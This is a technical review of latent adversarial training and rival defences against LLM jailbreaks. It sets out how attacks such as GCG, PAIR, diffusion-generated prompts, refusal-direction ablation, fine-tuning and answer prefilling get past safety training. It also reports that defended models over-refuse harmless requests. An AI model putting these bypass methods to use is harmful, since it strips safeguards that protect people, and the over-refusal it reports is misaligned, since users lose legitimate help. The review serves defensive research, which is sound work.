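LAT did much better than embedding-space training (CAT) here. Both LAT models had a lower any-attack rate than the CAT model and answered more of the harmless prompts. The same was true on Qwen2.5-14B, where the any-attack rate was 75.0% for LAT and 92.5% for CAT. The hidden layers looked more useful here than in Sheshadri and colleagues' own test on Llama 2, where they added little, but LAT and CAT also differ in other ways. The retrained LAT model did much worse on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, scoring 57.9%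 compared with 79.7% for CAT and 79.1% for the undefended model.

Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the released model's robustness with LAT's public code. Their retrained version had an any-attack rate of 67.5%, compared with 40% for the released model. It also answered more harmless prompts, so some of the difference may come from a balance that favored helpfulness more over robustness. On Zephyr-7B, they could not find a good balance. One LAT version had an any-attack rate of 97.5%, hardly better than the undefended model's 100%. Another lowered the rate to 52.5% but scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A longer search might have found better settings, but a developer applying LAT to a new model would have to do the same search.

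With only forty requests, chance can also change the results a lot. When the team ran its attacks three times against the same CAT version of Zephyr, the any-attack rate was 70%, 40% and 55%. PAIR's rate alone ranged from 5% to 42.5%. Models with middle-range robustness vary most, and the released LAT model is probably one of them. Dékány and colleagues describe its robustness as comparable to MixAT's, despite the 15-point gap in the table.

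Attacks also do better when they can respond to the model they are attacking. PAIR broke the released LAT model on 20% of requests when it could use that model's replies, but on only 5% to 7.5% when it reused prompts written for three versions of Zephyr. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) found an even larger difference on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. An adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against untargeted LAT and 30% against targeted LAT, while GCG succeeded only 1% of the time against each. The adaptive attack's lower success rate against targeted LAT also supports Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that training against a targeted adversary protects better than training against an untargeted one.

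### Adding rephrased prompts to training

MixAT first rewrites a harmful request, then disturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of request $x$, the adversary can choose anything in

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The method applies this to about half of the training batches and disturbs plain requests in the others.

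The two-dimensional example shows why this might help. The unseen prompt at $(1.5, 0)$ was outside the disc of radius 1 around the plain request. If a rephrasing of the request produces $(0.8, 0)$, a disc of the same radius around it covers the unseen prompt, which is 0.7 away. Rephrasing can extend the covered region in the direction that real prompts take, without raising $\varepsilon$.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. On Llama-3-8B, the any-attack rate was 70.0% after training on rephrasings alone and 82.5% after training with embedding disturbances alone. Alternating between the two lowered it to 37.5%, and applying the disturbances to the rephrasings lowered it to 25.0%. When the team prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of adapting them to the model as it trained, the rate rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

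MixAT trained on PAP's rephrasings, so PAP's 0% success rate against it is little evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks. PAIR is fairly similar to PAP, since it also rewrites requests in ordinary language. GCG is much less like anything in the training data, and it broke the MixAT model on 22.5% of requests, compared with none for the released LAT model. Adding some GCG prompts to the training reduced that to 2.5% and the any-attack rate to 15.0%, but training took nearly eight times as long. Since LAT resists GCG well and MixAT resists rewritten prompts well, it seems worth trying to disturb the hidden layers on rephrased prompts, instead of only the embeddings as MixAT does.

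### A newer attack that broke almost every defence

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no access to its target. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, not just at the end. Given the start of a harmful answer, this model generates natural-sounding prompts that might have led to it. The team generated 2,000 prompts for each of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours and counted the attack as successful on a behaviour if any prompt worked. The attack succeeded on 98% of behaviours against a LAT version of Llama-3-8B, 100% against representation rerouting and 88% against MixAT. Five older attacks had each succeeded on no more than 20% of behaviours against the LAT model.

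The number of attempts matters a great deal here. If each prompt works with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least one of $N$ prompts works is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N.$$

With $N = 2{,}000$, an $\alpha$ of 0.2% gives a success rate of 98%, so a model could withstand 998 of every 1,000 such prompts and still get LAT's score. With 100 prompts per behaviour, the same model would fail on only 18% of behaviours. In reality, $\alpha$ varies between behaviours, but Lüdke and colleagues found that adversarially trained models took more attempts to break.

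LAT may therefore protect a chat service that suspends users after a few suspicious requests. It protects a model much less if attackers can download it and query it as often as they like. The weakness extends beyond small open models. With 100 prompts per behaviour, the attack succeeded on 53% of behaviours against ChatGPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, propose an explanation for the failure. Adversarial training is meant to minimise the average worst-case loss over all the prompts people might write, but it can only average over a fixed training set. In the terms of the coverage argument, it covers small regions around too few points. A better search for disturbances finds more failures near each training prompt, but it doesn't help with prompts far from all of them, such as the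 same request in the past tense or in another language.

The proposed remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates 1,000 diffusion prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 that work best on the undefended model, and perturbs their embeddings during training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed on Llama-3-8B for JailbreakBench's behaviours. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a request.

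| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding-space (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Representation rerouting | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts, no disturbance | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

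Without the diffusion attack, LAT's any-attack rate would fall from 94% to at most 25%, the sum of the rates for the other attacks, including plain requests at 1%. Adding an attack can raise an any-attack rate but never lower it, so the rate means little without a list of the attacks used. Three different teams testing LAT versions of Llama-3-8B have measured any-attack rates of 10%, 40% and 94%.

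DAT trains on prompts from the diffusion attack, so its 32% against that attack doesn't measure robustness to unseen attacks. It isn't clearly better than embedding-space training against the other attacks, with a higher rate for GCG and a lower one for PAIR. Hu and colleagues therefore show that a developer can repair this weakness after somebody discovers it, which is useful, but LAT was meant to protect against attacks that developers hadn't seen. The comparison also suggests that LAT lacks training prompts like the diffusion ones. Training on both diffusion prompts and disturbances stopped most Best-of-N and diffusion attacks. The model remained open to Best-of-N without the disturbances, and to the diffusion attack without the diffusion prompts.

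The quality of the training prompts also mattered. At the same level of helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective and 46% for one trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour. More data did not help much unless the prompts resembled ones that make a model fail.

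Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on real ones. If the absolute value of the robust loss never exceeds $M$, and the generator's distribution of prompts is on average within $\epsilon$ of the real one in total variation distance, the two average losses differ by at most $2M\epsilon$. The bound applies to the average over naturally occurring prompts. An attacker has no reason to sample from that distribution, and a prompt that hardly anyone would write can break a model while barely changing the average.

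LAT makes the older attacks less successful, though its effect is smaller in some outside tests than in its designers' own. *SoK* defines a defence's success as the share of an attack's success rate on the undefended model that the defence removes, which allows a rough comparison between teams with different attack strengths and graders. On Llama-3-8B, LAT removed 70% of PAIR's successes and 100% of GCG's in Dékány and colleagues' test of the released model, 50% and 77% in Hu and colleagues', and 44% and 71% in Lüdke and colleagues'. Sheshadri and colleagues' own figures work out at 63% and 95%.

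### Refusals and lost abilities

Two of these teams also found that LAT made Llama-3-8B refuse many more harmless requests. The share of XSTest prompts it answered fell from 98.0% to 63.6% in Dékány and colleagues' test of the released model, and from 66.0% to 44.4% in Hu and colleagues' test. The teams evidently scored the answers differently, since their figures for the undefended model are so far apart, but the share fell by about a third in both tests.

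Much of the disagreement with Sheshadri and colleagues, whose model answered nearly all of their harmless requests, comes from the choice of test. Dékány and colleagues also gave the released model 40 simple harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests. It answered all of them, so these questions on their own would have suggested that LAT caused no over-refusal.

Li and colleagues' testers noticed that the LAT model sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one, and they found it very hard to get the conversation going again. Neither kind of test can detect this problem. The model also tended to cut off its answers partway through. One tester wrote that all of the defended models were too safe and that, as a user, they would look for something else. These comments come from an optional survey of people whose job was to provoke the models, so they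 don't show how often an ordinary user would meet the problem. Over-refusal tests would miss refusals that carry over from an earlier question, because they normally put each question in a fresh conversation.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* trained four models with LAT as a baseline for its own defence, and these lost the most ability of the LAT models. The paper defines safety as 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, here over 12 jailbreaks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and fluency is a grader's rating of how well the model writes in response to plain harmful requests.

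| Model | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100 |

The models that LAT made safer also became worse at following instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT removed nearly all the harm that StrongREJECT measured, but the model could no longer follow most instructions and wrote badly even when refusing. On Qwen, it removed just over half of the harm and did very little damage to the model. LAT also damaged the two Gemma models, but this barely showed in their scores on MMLU, one of Sheshadri and colleagues' main measures of how much LAT degrades a model.

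These figures probably overstate how much well-tuned LAT degrades a model. The team used the same settings for all four models, although the same perturbation bound can disrupt one network much more than another. That alone could explain why LAT severely degraded Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed Qwen. The safety scores may also be too high, because over half of the test requests came from AdvBench, which also inspired LAT's training requests.

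The paper's own defence has the practical advantage that a developer can adjust its strength while the model is running. Dékány and colleagues found a way to do something similar for models trained with LoRA adapters, which add a small correction $AB$ to each original weight matrix $W_0$. Multiplying the correction by a number $\lambda$ gives

$$W = W_0 + \lambda AB,$$

so $\lambda = 0$ restores the original model and $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained one. For MixAT on Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability. The team tried this only on MixAT and CAT, but LAT usually trains the same kind of adapter, so a developer could weaken an overcautious LAT model in this way without retraining it.

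## Do activation attacks and prompt attacks exploit the same weaknesses?

LAT trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, but attackers usually use prompts. If activation attacks and prompt attacks exploit the same weaknesses, training against activation attacks should also help against prompt attacks, and developers could use activation attacks to check whether a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. Researchers have looked for evidence of shared weaknesses by comparing many attacks on many models and by measuring how jailbreaks change a model's activations.

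### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The largest comparison comes from Che and colleagues' unlearning benchmark. They used all eight saved versions from each of the eight methods, plus one public model, to test whether tampering predicts the success of unfamiliar prompt attacks.

Five of the eleven attacks changed the prompt. They included GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR and a prefix the team wrote by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two perturbed its activations, one at the embeddings and one at layer 5. Another pruned (deleted) 15% of the weights. The remaining three fine-tuned the model, one on harmless Wikipedia text ("benign fine-tuning") and two on biology papers. Every attack had to be universal, meaning that the same prefix, suffix or perturbation was used for all the questions. Attacks are usually easier in LAT, because the adversary can fit a new perturbation to each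 prompt.

Che and colleagues measured how much each of eleven attacks raised each model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They then applied principal component analysis, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, to find a few combinations of attacks that accounted for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have accounted for only 27%. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

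The 89% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis used raw gains in accuracy, which gave more weight to attacks whose gains varied more across models. For example, if all eleven attacks were unrelated, but gains from the two biology fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points and gains from the other nine had one of 5, three components would still explain about 70% of the variation. In the actual analysis, the first component did mainly separate these two fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

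Attacks can also succeed together for reasons other than a shared weakness. Under any attack, a model that has unlearned thoroughly has more to regain than one that has barely unlearned anything. The weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 65 models are also far from independent because snapshots from the same training run resemble each other, so Che and colleagues don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

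### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

Four of the tampering attacks (the two activation attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning) tended to work better on the models where the best prompt attack worked better. This is the main evidence that robustness to activation attacks helps predict robustness to prompt attacks.

Prompt attacks predicted one another even better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Adding tampering attacks as predictors didn't consistently improve predictions of how well a typical prompt attack would do, but it did improve predictions for the most successful prompt attack on each model, which matters more for safety. With four predictors, the fit rose from 0.77 using only prompt attacks to 0.83 when the set could include tampering attacks, where 1 is perfect. The five best sets of three predictors each contained at least one tampering attack, but none contained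 the attack on layer 5, which is the most similar to LAT's adversary.

Che and colleagues think this understates the value of tampering, because a truly new attack would resemble the known ones less than GCG resembles AutoPrompt. They could partly check this because some of the team worked at AISI and ran a proprietary prompt attack, whose details they kept from the colleagues who built the defences. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted its success reasonably well. Both damage or shift the weights a little without searching for a way to make the model fail, and that may be enough to reveal that the unlearning was shallow. The activation attacks were worse predictors of the proprietary attack, which is the closest in the study to an unforeseen one.

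The team also tried a different set of biology questions from AISI. Scores on the WMDP questions partly predicted the results ($r = 0.64$), and the success of tampering on WMDP predicted little of the remaining variation, again except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. What developers learn from tampering on one task may therefore not apply to another.

Fine-tuning on biology papers gives a developer a cautious estimate of how much prompt attacks could recover in the worst case. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as AISI's secret attack on 60.

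But the estimate can be very loose, and it can rank models in the wrong order. The representation-rerouting model did better than the RMU model against prompts but worse against tampering, which raised its score far more than any prompt did. Fine-tuning is also an attack on the weights, so these results don't support the idea that disturbing activations has a stronger version of the effect a prompt has.

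### Nine models and a multi-turn attack

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison for jailbreaks, which are closer to the main use of LAT, but they had only nine models. All were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the original, Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model, the control model with refusal training alone, and an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of single-turn prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

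They did find a correlation with Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. This is encouraging because human testers had so much success against LAT in long conversations. But the correlation is fragile, because one of the nine models was uncensored. That model already complied with harmful requests, so no attack could raise its score much, and one such model in a group of nine can create a correlation on its own.

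Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best single-turn prompt attack on every model except the uncensored one. It did not usually beat Cascade, a multi-turn attack, so a developer can't treat fine-tuning results as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve in a conversation.

### Measuring with an attack and training against it

A strong correlation would justify using activation attacks to measure a model's robustness, but it would not show that training against them makes the model robust to prompt attacks.

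Suppose an activation attack succeeds on 50% of harmful requests. On 30% of requests it uses a weakness that prompts can also reach, and on the other 20% it creates states that no prompt produces. A prompt attack succeeds on 40%, which includes the same 30% and another 10% where only prompts work. If models differ mainly in the shared part, the two success rates will rise and fall together across models. Now suppose LAT lowers the activation attack's rate to 35%. The prompt attack's rate drops to 25% if LAT fixed 15 points of the shared weakness, but stays at 40% if LAT fixed 15 points that only the activation attack could reach. The developer sees 35% in both cases, and the training loss does not favour the better outcome.

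A measure can therefore lose its value once developers train against it. A direct test would compare models that score equally under activation attacks, some trained with LAT and some without, and check whether new prompts break the LAT models more often. Nobody seems to have done this. Che and colleagues came close. They studied eight unlearning methods, including RMU with LAT, and tested their predictions on each method after fitting them to the other seven. But they published only averages over the methods, not the separate result for RMU with LAT.

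There is some indirect evidence from a training method whose designers first measured what jailbreaks do inside a model and then trained against that.

### One direction behind several jailbreaks

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argue that very different jailbreaks all work by weakening the same internal signal. They build on a discovery by Andy Arditi and others that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in activation space. To find it, they average the activations at the end of 500 harmful requests and subtract the average for 500 harmless ones:

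$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They do this separately at each layer. To attack a model, they remove the part of each activation that lies along this direction and substitute the average value for harmless requests. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1 and $m$ is that average value, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r + m\,\hat r.$$

Suppose the direction is the first of two coordinates, a harmful request produces the activation $(3, 2)$, and harmless requests average 0.5 on the first coordinate. The attack changes the activation to $(0.5, 2)$. The later layers then receive an activation that matches the harmless average along this direction and is otherwise unchanged. Researchers call this refusal ablation.

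The team then took prompts from four jailbreak methods (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates) that had succeeded on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or Gemma-7B. On average, each method moved the activations away from the refusal direction far more than expected by chance. When the team reset the activations along this direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. The reset barely affected the models' general abilities, so it hadn't stopped the jailbreaks by breaking the models.

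Later work supports the first of these findings. Coalson and Hong (2026) found in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that six kinds of jailbreak weakened the signal along the refusal direction by as much as 83%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a similar decline.

These results don't quite prove that jailbreaks share a mechanism. The refusal direction runs from harmless requests to harmful ones, so any prompt that makes a harmful request look more harmless will tend to shift the model's activations against that direction, however the prompt works. The reset experiment is also inconclusive, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a harmless request, so restoring it might stop a jailbreak that had worked by some other route. In a control experiment on one defended version of Gemma-2-9B, Coalson and Hong found that restoring the direction cut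 the success rate of FlipAttack, which scrambles word order, from 82% to zero, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The direction therefore matters, but the attack may also have changed other things.

Yu and colleagues also say that ablation approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and the refusal direction did nearly the most damage at the last few layers. But random directions are as weak a baseline here as they were in Casper et al.'s image experiment. Perturbations found by an optimiser like the one LAT uses would have been a much harder test.

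### Training with the refusal direction removed

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces LAT's search with this calculation. Every four training steps, it recomputes the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. About half the time, it removes this direction from the activations of harmful requests, mostly over the last three quarters of the layers, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model must learn to recognise a harmful request from the remaining information, which is the 2 in the example above. ReFAT also trains the model normally on harmless requests to keep it useful.

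Yu and colleagues estimate that ReFAT takes about a tenth as much compute as LAT because it needs no gradient search. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three graders. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released.

| Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Human-written | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
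| Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Embedding-space (CAT) | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 10.4 |

ReFAT did better than LAT against PAIR and worse against GCG. Training on the shared direction alone made the model more robust to prompts not used in training, so the direction seems real enough to be useful. Results on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were also good, with GCG's success rate on Gemma falling from 61.4% to 11.6%.

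The table also gives some indirect evidence that training against ablation makes it a less reliable measure of robustness to other attacks. Before any training, ablation was the most successful attack on all three models, so a developer could have used it as a rough worst case. After ReFAT, it was still the most successful only on Gemma. On Llama-3-8B, ablation's success rate fell by 80%, GCG's by 51% and PAIR's by 62%, which is what one would expect if some of the improvement was specific to ablation. The effect is moderate, though, and on Gemma all three rates fell by about the same proportion.

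Some GCG prompts still worked on the ReFAT model by getting it to switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless requests they used to compute the direction, which were in standard English. Hu and colleagues make a similar criticism of adversarial training in general. ReFAT was also among the methods that did little against the code-based CodeChameleon attack in Chen and colleagues' tests. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

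### When the two kinds of attack disagree

In Yu and colleagues' test, LAT cut GCG's success rate by two thirds but ablation's by only about a sixth. Coalson and Hong found the same pattern in a larger comparison. They ablated two versions of the refusal direction, one computed from averages as above and one found by a gradient search. The table compares the resulting success rates, in percent, with those of prompt attacks on the same models.

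| Model and training | PAIR | Average of six prompt attacks | Ablation (averages) | Ablation (gradient search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAT | 6.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 31.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 5.5 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 15.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LAT | 15.0 | 3.3 | 56.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CAT | 15.5 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
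| Gemma-2-9B, LAT | 17.5 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CAT | 23.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The two Gemma-2-2B models were almost equally robust to prompts, but ablation broke one on more than half of the requests and the other on almost none. It is more worrying for a developer when a model resists ablation but not prompts. On Llama-2-7B, embedding-space training (CAT) lowered the success rate of ablation from 66.5% to zero, while PAIR's rose from 11.0% to 31.0%. Anyone who tested that model only with ablation would have thought it almost perfectly robust. CAT trains against perturbed embeddings rather than ablation, so this isn't an exact case of training against the attack used for evaluation, but it shows that training against one kind of activation attack can make another fail while prompts still jailbreak the model.

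DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, is a closer case because it trains with the averaged direction removed at random layers and positions. On Gemma-2-2B, both versions of ablation succeeded more than 90% of the time before this training. Afterwards, the averaged-direction version succeeded 0% of the time and the gradient-search version 22%. The choice of training target may not explain this gap, since some CAT models show a similar one without having trained against either version.

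The LAT results may be partly explained by a difference between LAT's adversary, which can lower a signal by a limited amount, and ablation, which removes it. Suppose a model refuses whenever a signal exceeds 1, and harmful requests normally produce a signal of 3. A disturbance that lowers the signal by 2.5 makes the model comply. If LAT raises the signal to 6, the model still refuses under the same disturbance. Ablation, however, sets the signal to zero, or to its value on harmless requests, no matter how large it was. LAT could therefore protect a model against jailbreaks that weaken the signal but not against an attack that deletes it. No one has tested this explanation. It fits the results on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but not those on Gemma-2-9B, where ablation failed after LAT.

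### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Research on how models represent harm suggests that jailbreaks may not all share a single mechanism. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measures a model's recognition that a request is harmful at the last token of the request, and its tendency to refuse just after that token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harm recognition and refusal nearly coincide around layer 12 but are close to perpendicular at layer 27.

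At layer 27, successful DAN jailbreaks, which give the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm-recognition signal intact. Successful PAIR jailbreaks suppressed harm recognition but not refusal. Successful CodeAttack jailbreaks, which hide the request in computer code, suppressed both signals, and their prompts were close to ordinary harmless ones. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites earlier studies that also disagree about which of the two signals a jailbreak weakens.

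Yu and colleagues had counted PAIR among the attacks that suppress refusal. The disagreement may be largely about what to call the direction. Yu and colleagues took theirs from a single position at the end of the user's message, where it could mix recognition with refusal, and that mixing could make several mechanisms look like one.

The result for CodeAttack may also explain why LAT and ReFAT did so little against CodeChameleon. Both methods perturb the activations of plain harmful requests. A request disguised as code may produce activations closer to those of harmless programming questions, and training the model to refuse everything with similar activations would make it useless to programmers.

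Chua and colleagues found that recognition of harm often returned once the model had begun to answer. It returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack, but too late to change the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT disturbs activations only at the prompt's positions, so it doesn't directly train the model to act on recognition that returns during the answer. Chua and colleagues' training method, HARC, ties recognition to refusal in both the prompt and the answer. It cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67.

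### What LAT does to the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how LAT changes the refusal direction. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two further-trained versions, one with embedding-space adversarial training and one with LAT at layer 4. They used the untargeted LAT of Casper et al., so the results may not hold for targeted LAT.

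They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, subtracted one request's activations from the other's in each pair, and used singular value decomposition to see how many directions these differences occupy. The $k$th component's share of the variation is $\sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$th singular value. If every pair differed along the same line, the first component's share would be 100%.

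LAT made refusal more concentrated overall, although the team had expected it to scatter refusal over many directions, making it harder to remove. The first two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% after embedding-space training. Most of the increase over the original came from the second component, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%, while the first component's share rose from 49% to 54%.

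Abbas and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction at every layer and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They also tested directions taken from one model on another. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, so higher is better.

| Model | Own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
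| Embedding-space training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

When all three models were attacked with the same direction, the LAT model refused most often, though its small lead over the embedding-trained model could be due to chance. When each was attacked with its own direction, the LAT model refused least often, and the embedding-trained model refused much more often. Abbas and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which LAT helps against attacks taken from other models but makes a model more vulnerable to attacks made from its own activations.

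The embedding-trained model may also just yield a poor attack. It still refused 38.1% of requests when attacked with its own direction, but only 13.7% when attacked with the LAT model's, so its refusals were not hard to remove. An attacker with access to all three models would use the LAT direction on each, and the LAT model would then refuse more often than the other two. On this reading, LAT made refusal slightly more robust but also much easier to locate. All the rates are low, though, and the study counted refusals rather than harmful answers, so some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been nonsense.

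### Has the harmful behaviour gone?

If people can reach a model only through a chat window, suppressing harmful answers would be enough as long as no prompt could undo the suppression. Researchers hoped that LAT would go further and remove the circuitry behind the behaviour, but for jailbreaks it mostly hasn't. Deleting one direction made the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released give harmful answers to 45.0% of requests in Yu and colleagues' test and 51.5% in Coalson and Hong's. Fine-tuning with no more than 64 examples and 16 steps also jailbroke every safety-tuned model that Che and colleagues tested, including this one.

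The LAT version of Gemma-2-9B, which ablation hardly affected, is not necessarily an exception. A model that can still answer harmful requests can keep refusing them after losing one refusal direction because it has others. Coalson and Hong's own defence creates such backups deliberately. In each of ten rounds, it finds a refusal direction and trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed. Removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised harmful answers to only 1%, compared with 97% for a version of the defence that removed only the latest direction in each round.

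The model with ten directions refused almost every harmful prompt, and the six prompt attacks had an average success rate of 0.5% against it. But when Coalson and Hong supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, the model continued with a harmful answer for at least 83% of the requests.
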